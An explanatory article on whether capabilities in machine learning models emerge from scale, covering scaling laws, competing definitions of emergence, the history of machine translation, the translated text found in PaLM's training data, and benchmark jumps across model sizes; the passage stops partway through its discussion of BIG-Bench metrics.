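# Emergent capability from scale in machine learning: what more data produces, what was designed, and what can be predicted

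## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

In machine learning, people write a procedure that fits a large mathematical function to examples, and the fitted function takes the place of hand-written rules. Engineers make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by fitting, or training, such a function to predict the next word of a text. The finished models can also translate, write computer programs and do arithmetic, and they generally do these things better when trained with more text and computing power. This has led to a popular claim that behaviour that looks like intelligence results from large amounts of data, and that nobody designs it.

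The claim circulates in looser and stricter versions. A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* declared that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites the line in an explainer as an exaggeration, because no scientific definition ever included self-teaching. With that removed, three separate claims remain:

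- A model's capability rises with its scale, meaning its size, the amount of its training data and the computation spent on training it.
- The capability is undesigned: engineers built no part of the system specifically to produce it.
- The capability arrives suddenly as scale grows, or nobody could forecast it from smaller models.

Any of these can hold without the others. For example, nobody writes the rules of addition into a language model, yet large ones can add three-digit numbers. If a grader accepts only a wholly correct sum, scores stay low across a range of model sizes and then jump. CSET reports that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford gave partial credit instead, the models' success at predicting each digit rose smoothly with scale. Getting the digits right is therefore an undesigned ability that develops gradually. An ability can also be designed and appear suddenly.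 In an example adapted from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a program whose every line may have been written by a programmer fails until its final control loop is added, and then works.

"Sudden" and "unforeseen" are also separate properties. Engineers with the right measurement can forecast a steep rise in an ability, and a slow rise can surprise people who never thought to test for it.

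### What engineers choose and what they leave to training

Engineers choose the architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that text passes through. For language models this is nearly always the Transformer, a stack of similar layers. Engineers also choose the number and width of the layers, though these choices matter less than one might expect. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while holding model size fixed, and prediction quality barely changed.

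They also choose the training objective (here, predicting the next piece of text) and the data, including how much comes from each source. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the mix for Chinchilla, a model from the company DeepMind, as 45% from a web collection called MassiveWeb, 30% from books, 10% from a second web collection, 10% from news, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia. Training in those proportions used the Wikipedia text 3.4 times over, but only about an eighth of the available code.

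This first stage is called pretraining. It is followed by post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Instruction tuning is a common form of post-training in which engineers train the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it responds to requests it was not trained on. Because engineers use post-training to produce particular behaviour, a skill found only in the finished chatbot is weaker evidence of an undesigned ability than the same skill in the pretrained model.

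Nobody writes the rules that the model ends up using. A neural network starts as a function full of random numbers. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each number so that the output moves closer to the desired one, and training repeats this over the whole body of data. To use CSET's examples, trained models learn that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" requires an object, though programmers never enter either fact. Researchers describe this as "discovered, not designed", a phrase that also appears in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

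A model's training data may contain many examples of an ability that nobody designed. Web text, for instance, includes sums with their answers and sentences beside their translations. Rogers and Luccioni, in *Position* (2023), count at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models, and the definitions they discuss differ on whether such examples rule out emergence. Under one, a property is emergent only if the model saw no training data for it. Another also accepts properties that the training data taught directly, provided that the developers did not know it had done so. The second definition is very easy to satisfy, since no developer has read billions of words of training text, and it describes the developers' knowledge more than the model.

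### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its size, N, is the number of parameters it has. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. Models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 distinct tokens.

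Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections to the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Chinchilla, with its 1.4 trillion training tokens, the product is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Under this rule, doubling the data at a fixed model size doubles the compute.

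Loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. This penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one in ten and 6.91 for one in a thousand. The loss is the average of these penalties. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

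Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's average loss is the same as if it guessed evenly among 7.4 tokens. Losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because a different vocabulary changes what the model has to predict.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this one to their final losses:

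L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many words could reasonably come next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to results.

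The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 data points from the colours of a published chart, excluded five outliers and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

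| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Suppose Chinchilla's developers had doubled its training data from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens without changing its size. With the corrected constants, the data term starts at 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or about 0.075. Doubling D divides this term by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29, which cuts it by 22% to about 0.058. (With the original exponent, the cut is 18%.) The other two terms do not change, so total loss falls from about 1.974 to 1.957, and perplexity from 7.20 to 7.08.

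That is a small improvement for twice the compute, and the next doubling would bring a smaller one. Halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much data. Even with unlimited data, a model of this size would have a loss of about 1.90, because the size penalty and E would remain. The formula also covers only the average loss over all tokens, and we cannot tell from a change of 0.017 in that average whether the model has just learned to add. Forecasts of particular abilities have been much less consistently accurate than forecasts of loss.

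Researchers still rely on the formula as a convenient summary, although other curves fit better. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the fitting method widely used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that fits several sets of training runs better. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds the original formula's fit "relatively poor" compared with more flexible statistical methods, but those methods imply nearly the same split of compute between model size and data.

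Hoffmann and colleagues revised earlier work mainly on how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formulas had no floor like E, although they noted that the curves must flatten eventually. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, which means about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

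DeepMind tested the advice to train smaller models on more data by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, over seven points above Gopher. This is good evidence that earlier models had been trained on too little data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

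Accounts differ on why the earlier advice was wrong. Hoffmann's group points first to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the model shrink during training. The earlier study used one schedule for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. This made training on less data seem less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the difference between the two studies to the earlier one's small models and its exclusion of embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, from their size.

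The revised rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often choose to train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Three meanings of "emergence"

Machine learning took the word "emergence" from the study of complex systems, and most authors trace the idea to the physicist Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the rest of science from them. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote, and he described how quantitative differences become qualitative ones as systems grow. His central example was broken symmetry. The forces between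 atoms have no preferred direction in space, yet a crystal made of those atoms has definite axes. In this sense, emergence means that a large collection has properties and regularities, not necessarily surprising ones, that cannot be usefully described by considering its parts one at a time.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, took the idea from Anderson by way of the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and narrowed it. They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". They report that performance typically stays near random up to a threshold of scale, then rises steeply. They collected dozens of cases, from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian.

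As CSET observes, the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper depends on both. An ability's absence in small models also does not establish that it was unpredictable, since some other measurement on those models might have made it possible to predict the ability. Wei and colleagues plotted abilities against compute and parameters but not training data, because many model families used the same amount of data at every size. A jump on their charts therefore cannot establish the popular claim that more data produced the ability.

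Later writers have kept the three claims together. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) says that "emergence" popularly means that a model, once scaled up, suddenly displays capabilities nobody explicitly taught it. When one word covers all three claims, readers can mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for the others.

Krakauer and colleagues, all three affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, want the older and stricter meaning back. For them emergence requires a coarse-grained description, one that replaces a mass of small details with a few large-scale variables and still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics is their model case. It predicts the flow of water from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking a single molecule. No abrupt change is necessary. They list five signs, of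 which at least some should be present:

- a new internal organisation that appears as components are added;
- a rapid change of phase, as when water freezes;
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- competence that carries over from one task to different ones.

Emergence is harder to identify in software, because any engineered system has large-scale behaviour that hides its small parts. "Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" therefore separates two cases. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple components with simple interactions produce complex structure, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs complex structure from its surroundings, as brains and economies do. Language models are knowledge-in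 systems, since training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous record of human knowledge. A high test score may reflect only how much knowledge went in, so establishing emergence requires looking for new organisation inside the network.

Krakauer and colleagues' nearest example of emergence in language modelling is OthelloGPT, a Transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown, without any increase in scale. They stop short of calling this emergence because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

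This standard is more demanding than the claim that abilities are undesigned. If a network added correctly by using thousands of special cases that no engineer wrote, its skill would be undesigned but, on the stricter definition, not emergent. Krakauer and colleagues do question the absence of design when they suggest that training on language may have implicitly "programmed" the models. This is partly right, since the knowledge in the text came from people. But those people were not building a language model, and the engineers who selected the text did not write the procedures that training extracted from it. The data is therefore a designed input mostly in the sense that engineers selected it.

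Finally, they distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it cannot connect its functions by analogy or use them for a new purpose. They define intelligence as solving a wide range of problems quickly and with few resources, using a few compact concepts such as the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, light and sound. In their view, language models show at most emergent capability, and emergent intelligence remains unproven. Much of that conclusion follows from their definition. Someone who measures intelligence by the range of problems solved, regardless of the resources used, could accept all their evidence and still disagree, and higher benchmark scores would not resolve the disagreement.

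## Translation: what more data bought and what was designed

Engineers have built three very different kinds of system that can translate, so we can compare what they designed and what came from data in each. In the 2000s they assembled statistical systems from parts that each had a specified job. In the 2010s they trained neural networks on translated sentences and specified much less. General language models then began to translate, although their developers had not built them to do it.

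### How BLEU scores a translation

Researchers have measured most of this progress with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a system's output with a human reference translation. A program calculates the proportion of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for its sequences of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four proportions and takes the fourth root. Outputs shorter than the reference lose points, since a system could otherwise score well by producing only a few words that were likely to match.

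Suppose the reference is "the committee will publish its report on Friday morning" and the system writes "the report" instead of "its report". Eight of the system's nine words match. Its second "the" does not count because the reference contains only one. Six of the eight two-word sequences match, as do four of the seven three-word sequences and two of the six four-word sequences. The product of these four proportions is 0.127 and its fourth root is 0.597, so the score is 59.7.

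If the system gets every word right but inserts "not" before "publish", the proportions become 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and the score is 65.8. BLEU gives the higher score to the version that reverses the meaning. A good paraphrase, "on Friday morning the committee is going to release its findings", scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

Researchers pool the counts over many test sentences, which evens out some of these accidents but not all. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, notes that BLEU did not always agree with human judges. Critics also noticed early on that BLEU, which scores short phrases, might favour systems built from short phrases. BLEU is most useful for comparing similar systems on the same test set. A score of 30 on Spanish news does not indicate the same quality as a score of 30 on Bengali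 encyclopedia sentences.

### Statistical systems: designed parts and a great deal of text

In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave a keynote talk to translation researchers. One slide plotted accuracy against the number of words in the training text. Accuracy kept rising, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, co-written by someone who was in the room, describes people looking visibly shaken, since years of research on cleverer methods suddenly seemed irrelevant.

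Och's system chose translations by combining two estimates:

P(translation | source) ∝ P(translation) × P(source | translation)

The term P(source | translation) comes from a translation model, which estimates how well a candidate matches the foreign sentence. Engineers can train it only on parallel data, texts paired with their translations. P(translation) comes from a language model, which estimates how natural the candidate is as a sentence, and engineers can train it on any text in the target language. Spanish "té fuerte" could become "strong tea" or "powerful tea", and the language model gives "strong tea" a higher probability because English writers nearly always use that phrase. Untranslated text is far more plentiful than translated text, so Google could expand the language model's training data to a trillion words.

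Engineers decided in advance that the system would use phrases and probabilities, and how it would use them. The particular phrases and the values of the probabilities came from data. According to a University of Maryland lecture, the system first works out which words correspond in pairs of translated sentences, then extracts matching phrases, such as "la mesa pequeña" and "the small table". A separate program, the decoder, uses the two models to turn a foreign sentence into an English one.

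*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described Google's language model, which was trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive tokens. Such a model estimates the next word from how often each possible word followed the last few words in the training text. Even an enormous table lacks most possible sequences, so the model also needs a smoothing method to give some probability to sequences it has never seen. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best-known careful method, takes a lot of computation at this size. Brants and colleagues replaced it with a cruder method that needs less computation, which they named Stupid Backoff, and found that its quality approached Kneser-Ney's as the training data grew.

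Each doubling of the training text on Och's slide brought an equal improvement. Saphra and colleagues report the same logarithmic pattern in every era of machine translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained a statistical English–Spanish system on larger and larger portions of one parallel collection. Its BLEU score rose from 16.4 to 28.4 over ten doublings, an average of 1.2 points each. Adding a language model trained on 2 billion words of additional text raised the score to 30.4. When the gain per doubling is fixed, going from 1 billion to 2 billion words improves the score only as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but requires a thousand times as much new text.

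In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all then at Google, argued more generally from this experience that memorisation is a good policy when there is a lot of training data. Pereira summed up the article as advice to stop trying to write extremely elegant theories and to "embrace complexity". Translation is harder than sorting documents into categories, yet statistical methods did better at it because much of the available text already demonstrated the task. The article explains that people translate every day for practical purposes, at the European Union and at news agencies for example, and so leave behind a huge record of inputs with the correct outputs.

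Later events mostly supported them. Academic researchers often improved translation by adding knowledge of grammar when they had little data, and Google tested such methods at full scale as they appeared. But according to Saphra and colleagues, Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when it was retired, and no invention based on syntax or semantics had lasted. Design still mattered in other ways. Commercial systems dominated translation into English for years, until an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly in 2013 thanks to KenLM, a program that stored and searched large language models efficiently.

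The same history counts against the claim that large amounts of data produce intelligent behaviour by themselves. Google's 2007 model was trained on more tokens than Chinchilla, which used 1.4 trillion. But it was a table of short word sequences, with no access to anything earlier than the last few words, so it could not follow an instruction or work through an argument, however much text Google added. It made translations more fluent because engineers had put it in a system that used it to favour fluent output.

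### Neural systems: steeper curves from a different design

A neural translation system replaces the separate models with one network. In the design that became standard, an encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the translation one token at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the decoder weight the source words differently at each step. Engineers chose this structure and trained all its parts together on parallel data, without defining phrases for it.

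Koehn and Knowles compared such a system with a statistical one by training both on the same portions of their English–Spanish collection, from 1/1024 of it to all of it.

| Share of the parallel data | English words (millions) | Neural BLEU | Statistical BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 1/16 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| All | 385.7 | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The curves crossed at about 15 million words. Below that, each doubling of the data helped the neural system far more, adding about 4 points on average between the first two rows of the table, against 1.4 for the statistical system. In the final four doublings, the neural system still gained slightly over 1.3 points each time, and the statistical system gained 0.9. Which design is better therefore depends on how much data there is. In 2007, a neural system of this kind would have had to beat a statistical system trained on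 a very large amount of data, and it would have lost for languages with little translated text.

A score of 1.6 does not show what the system had learned from little data. Koehn and Knowles printed its translations of one headline, about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election, at different data sizes. With 1/1024 of the data, the system wrote a fluent Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination, which had nothing to do with the source. With twice as much, it produced the words for "strategy" and "election", but also an unrelated mention of leaves from Ohio. At 1/128, it described a Republican strategy for "eliminating" Obama's re-election, and at 1/64 it wrongly called the strategy Syrian. From 1/32 onwards, the translation was correct. The system learned to write Spanish first and then got the meaning right a piece at a time, with setbacks. This is only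 one headline, but it shows that a fairly gradual change can produce a steep rise in a score.

More data also failed to help neural translation in one experiment. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on five separate collections: law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. The neural system trained only on the 3 million words of computing text scored 42.1 on computing text. The neural system trained on all five collections, with over fifty times as much text, scored 35.3. The statistical system's score rose from 39.8 to 44.7 with the same additional data. Systems trained only on a different kind of text did much worse than those trained on the matching collection or on all five. Given the German for "Look around you", the neural system trained on computing text produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls."

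Trained networks also used their designed parts in ways the designers had not specified. Koehn and Knowles found that attention could diverge dramatically from word alignment, the step it seems to replace, which matched source words to target words in statistical systems. Engineers designed the mechanism that let the network relate words to each other, and the network learned the relations in training.

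#### Laws for translation data

The loss of neural translation systems falls regularly enough to forecast as their parallel data grows. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) measured this relationship while varying the source of the data and the filtering method, adding artificial noise, and including sentence pairs in which another model had produced one side. These changes barely affected the exponent for data.

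When the exponent is stable, extra data can, within limits, make up for noisy data or a mediocre setup, and the amount needed can be calculated. Suppose two training setups share the exponent b in the data term B/D^b of the scaling law introduced earlier. The one with the larger B needs (B_worse/B_better)^(1/b) times as much data to reach the same loss. With b at 0.3, a B that is 10% larger requires about 37% more text.

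Users care about the translations, however, and loss is only an indirect measure of those. Gordon and colleagues (2021) connected the two. According to RWS's *Issue #170*, an article from a translation company, they found that BLEU is roughly exponential in the loss:

BLEU ≈ C × e^(−kL)

Here L is the loss, and C and k are constants fitted to results. Equivalently, BLEU falls as a power of perplexity. If k is 1, cutting the loss by 0.1 raises a score of 20 to 22.1 and a score of 35 to 38.7. As data grows, the loss falls more and more slowly, but each reduction of the same size adds more BLEU points than the last. The two effects partly cancel, which helps explain why a doubling of data gave a roughly constant gain over such a wide range.

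The formula fit best above 15 BLEU, so it is least reliable when a system is only starting to translate. Its constants also differed between language pairs, and even between training settings for the same pair. Someone planning to pay for new translations in a neglected language would therefore need to fit the formula to that language before using it to estimate the benefit. Gordon and colleagues gave a worked example of such an estimate, using a price of $10 per kilobyte.

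Once scores were high, more data improved them only slightly. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Auli, Ott and colleagues reached 29.3 BLEU on a standard English–German test, a record at the time. Training on a much larger collection of web translations raised the score to 29.8.

#### A language pair with no examples

For all these systems, engineers had supplied examples of exactly the translation they wanted. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes one that went further. Google supported over 100 languages and would have needed about 10,000 models to cover every combination separately. Instead, the team trained one network on many language pairs. They changed only the data, adding a marker at the start of each source sentence to name the language to translate into.

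Johnson and colleagues trained a model on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples and then asked it to translate Portuguese into Spanish. It produced reasonable translations, though it had never seen a Portuguese sentence paired with a Spanish one, and they call this a surprising benefit. An earlier group had aimed for this ability and achieved it only by training their model further on sentence pairs the model had generated.

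Under the strictest definition of emergence that Rogers and Luccioni collected, a model must have seen no training data for the ability. By that definition, this is a better case of emergence than most of what language models do. Design still contributed a good deal, because the engineers had used the same parameters for every language, so whatever the network learned about reading Portuguese was available when it wrote Spanish. The marker also let them request a combination that the data lacked. Johnson and colleagues present early evidence hinting that sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations whatever their language. Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, so success with them does not establish that any two languages would work as well.

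Sharing parameters also lowered some scores. English–French fell from about 39.0 to 36.8 when one model translated English into both French and German, with the smaller German collection repeated to match the French. In the opposite direction, French–English rose from 35.5 to 36.8 when one model of fixed size translated both languages into English.

### Language models and the translations hidden in their data

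OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM can translate, though they learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, call the results surprisingly good, especially for translation into English when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The paper that introduced GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had proposed that a model learning to predict varied text also learns the tasks the text happens to contain. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training data to check whether this explains its ability to translate.

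Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens of conversations, web pages, books, code, news and Wikipedia. Briakou and colleagues split this text into documents and fragments of documents, used a program to label the language of each word, and kept the pieces that contained a stretch of English and a stretch of any of 44 other languages. These bilingual pieces made up 1.4% of the total.

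Many of the bilingual pieces contained no translations. In a sample of 100 English–French pieces, 24 contained unrelated text that happened to share a page, 21 cited names or titles in the original language, and 10 were conversations that switched between languages. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had passages related in meaning, such as a French quotation that illustrated an English sentence. The labelling program had mislabelled the remaining five.

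Briakou and colleagues counted translations automatically, using a second network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings in any language. They paired sentences whose lists were close. They found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of the pieces, and more than 30 million pairs in total across all 44 languages. To check the quality of the pairs, they trained an ordinary French–English translation system from scratch on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation collection.

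One example they found is the abstract of a mathematics paper in English, followed by the same abstract in French. A model that can use the English half can predict the French half much more easily, so ordinary next-token training rewards translation on such a page without anyone at Google having to intend it. The number of translated pieces in a language also correlated strongly with the amount of ordinary text in it (0.94), so developers who gather more web text gather more translations without trying.

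To measure how much these examples contributed, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, once on a sample of the full mixture and once with the translated pieces removed. They replaced the removed text with other bilingual text to keep the total amount of data the same. The scores below are averages for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

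| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | BLEU, full mixture | BLEU, translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | none | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The translated pieces were only 0.5% of the training examples. When trained without them, the smaller model lost 59% of its score with no examples in the prompt, and the larger one lost under 8%. Briakou and colleagues then removed all text that their tools identified as non-English. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt, although it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

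This is the most direct evidence on where a language model's translation ability comes from. Hidden examples clearly account for much of the small model's ability. The larger model depended on them less, which suggests that larger models can learn from weaker clues, such as the similar spelling of related words. It may also have made better use of the foreign text and translations that the filters missed, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one was probably undertrained. Nobody removed the translations from the training data of the full PaLM, which is 67 times the size of the larger model.

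PaLM's ability was also easy to underestimate, because it often answered in the wrong language when given a standard prompt that named the target language in English and included no examples. Briakou and colleagues wrote the name in the target language ("Français:" instead of "French:"), a pattern they had found in the training data. For translation out of English, the share of sentences in the right language rose from 69% to 97%, and quality rose by 14 points on chrF, a 100-point score that works like BLEU but compares sequences of characters. The score for translation into Arabic rose from 20 to 51. With five examples in the prompt, the wording made no difference.

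### Did a Google model teach itself Bengali?

The *60 Minutes* broadcast of April 2023, the source of the line about systems "teaching themselves skills", used translation as its main example. According to BuzzFeed News, the correspondent, Scott Pelley, said that a Google program had adapted on its own to questions in Bengali, a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". The broadcast did not name the model, but a CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM.

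Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face and former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. If that percentage counts tokens, it comes to about 200 million of them. Google's spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions.

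Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a stronger claim when he presented PaLM in 2022, saying that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English." The search by Briakou and colleagues, two of them at Google, came out a month after the broadcast and contradicts him. They found 16,138 pieces of PaLM's training data containing Bengali–English translations, and 43,046 translated pairs. Their tools make mistakes, probably more in Bengali than in French, but Pichai would be right only if nearly all of the pairs were false.

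So PaLM's training data included both Bengali text and Bengali translated into English. Google's narrower statement still holds, because no engineer set translation as a goal or selected those pairs for that purpose. The ability was therefore undesigned in the sense used here, but much less mysterious than the broadcast suggested. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes an essay by Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, which argues that people who "create ignorance about the training data" will naturally find a system's performance surprising.

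Bender also asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues' results give a partial answer. PaLM scored 47.2 on chrF when translating about a thousand sentences from Wikipedia into Bengali, with five examples in the prompt. That was close to the average of 47.4 for the 29 languages with the least text in the study.

### Where more data still falls short

The Bengali and PaLM results suggest that general text helps translation when it contains enough of the right material. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tests this more systematically. The researchers pretrained models on different kinds and amounts of text, trained them further on varying numbers of translated sentences, and devised a score for how well the pretraining text matched the translation task. With a good match, BLEU rose smoothly as pretraining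 data grew, and they could fit a law to it. BLEU could fluctuate or fall when the match was poor, even as the loss kept improving. The researchers warn that developers who judge pretraining data by the loss alone may seriously misjudge which data is relevant and how much they need.

Gordon and colleagues studied systems trained on translations from the start, which limits where their exponential formula applies. The loss of such a system measures how well it predicts translations, so it is reasonable for BLEU to follow. A general model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting text that has little to do with the desired language pair.

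Languages with little text gain the most from scale and still have the widest gaps. Briakou and colleagues sorted their 44 languages by how much ordinary text in each PaLM's data contained. The table gives the average BLEU score for translation into English, with five examples in the prompt.

| Languages | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 540 billion (PaLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most text (4 languages) | 14.8 | 30.4 | 40.6 |
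| Medium (11) | 5.7 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Least text (29) | 0.8 | 6.6 | 35.4 |

For the 29 languages with the least text, the score rises from almost nothing to within about five points of the score for French and German. The table covers only three models, with a very wide gap between the second and the last, and PaLM also trained on several times more text than the small ones. It is therefore good evidence that scale helps, but almost no evidence of whether the improvement was sudden or gradual. The table also leaves out most of the world's languages. In 2023, Saphra and colleagues judged machine translation still impossible for the vast majority of an estimated 7,000 languages because there was too little data.

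For languages with plenty of text, the difficulty is now in measuring translation quality. WMT (2025), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, describes general translation between such languages as nearly human in quality, but the consistent use of specialised terms in science, finance and law as far from solved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", reports the conference's main competition, which invited systems for 30 language pairs. The organisers chose more complex source texts and supplied whole documents of several paragraphs, where older tests had used single sentences. Professional annotators assessed the translations, for most language pairs by marking the passages that contained errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi,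 Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models in 30 languages on five kinds of problem, including translation, linguistic reasoning and summarisation across languages. The BLEU scores of earlier decades remain useful for studying how each kind of system responded to data, but no conversion exists between them and these human ratings.

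## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and whether the jumps depend on the metric

Translation scores mostly rose steadily as engineers added data. But in 2022 researchers reported that many other abilities of language models were absent in small models and present in large ones, with little in between. Within a year a group at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

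### The surveys of 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) contrasts the smooth fall of a model's loss with abrupt gains in particular skills. Any one skill accounts for only a tiny part of what a model predicts, so it can change quickly while the average loss over all text barely moves. The paper compares this to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages do.

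Their clearest example is arithmetic. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. They also cite a family of Google models that write short programs. At 68 billion parameters, 6% of the generated programs solved the given problem. At 138 billion, 13% did, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

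To find out how common such jumps were, researchers needed many more tests. BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by researchers in many places, supplied them. Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who presented it in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, also proposed two measures of how a score responds to model size:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

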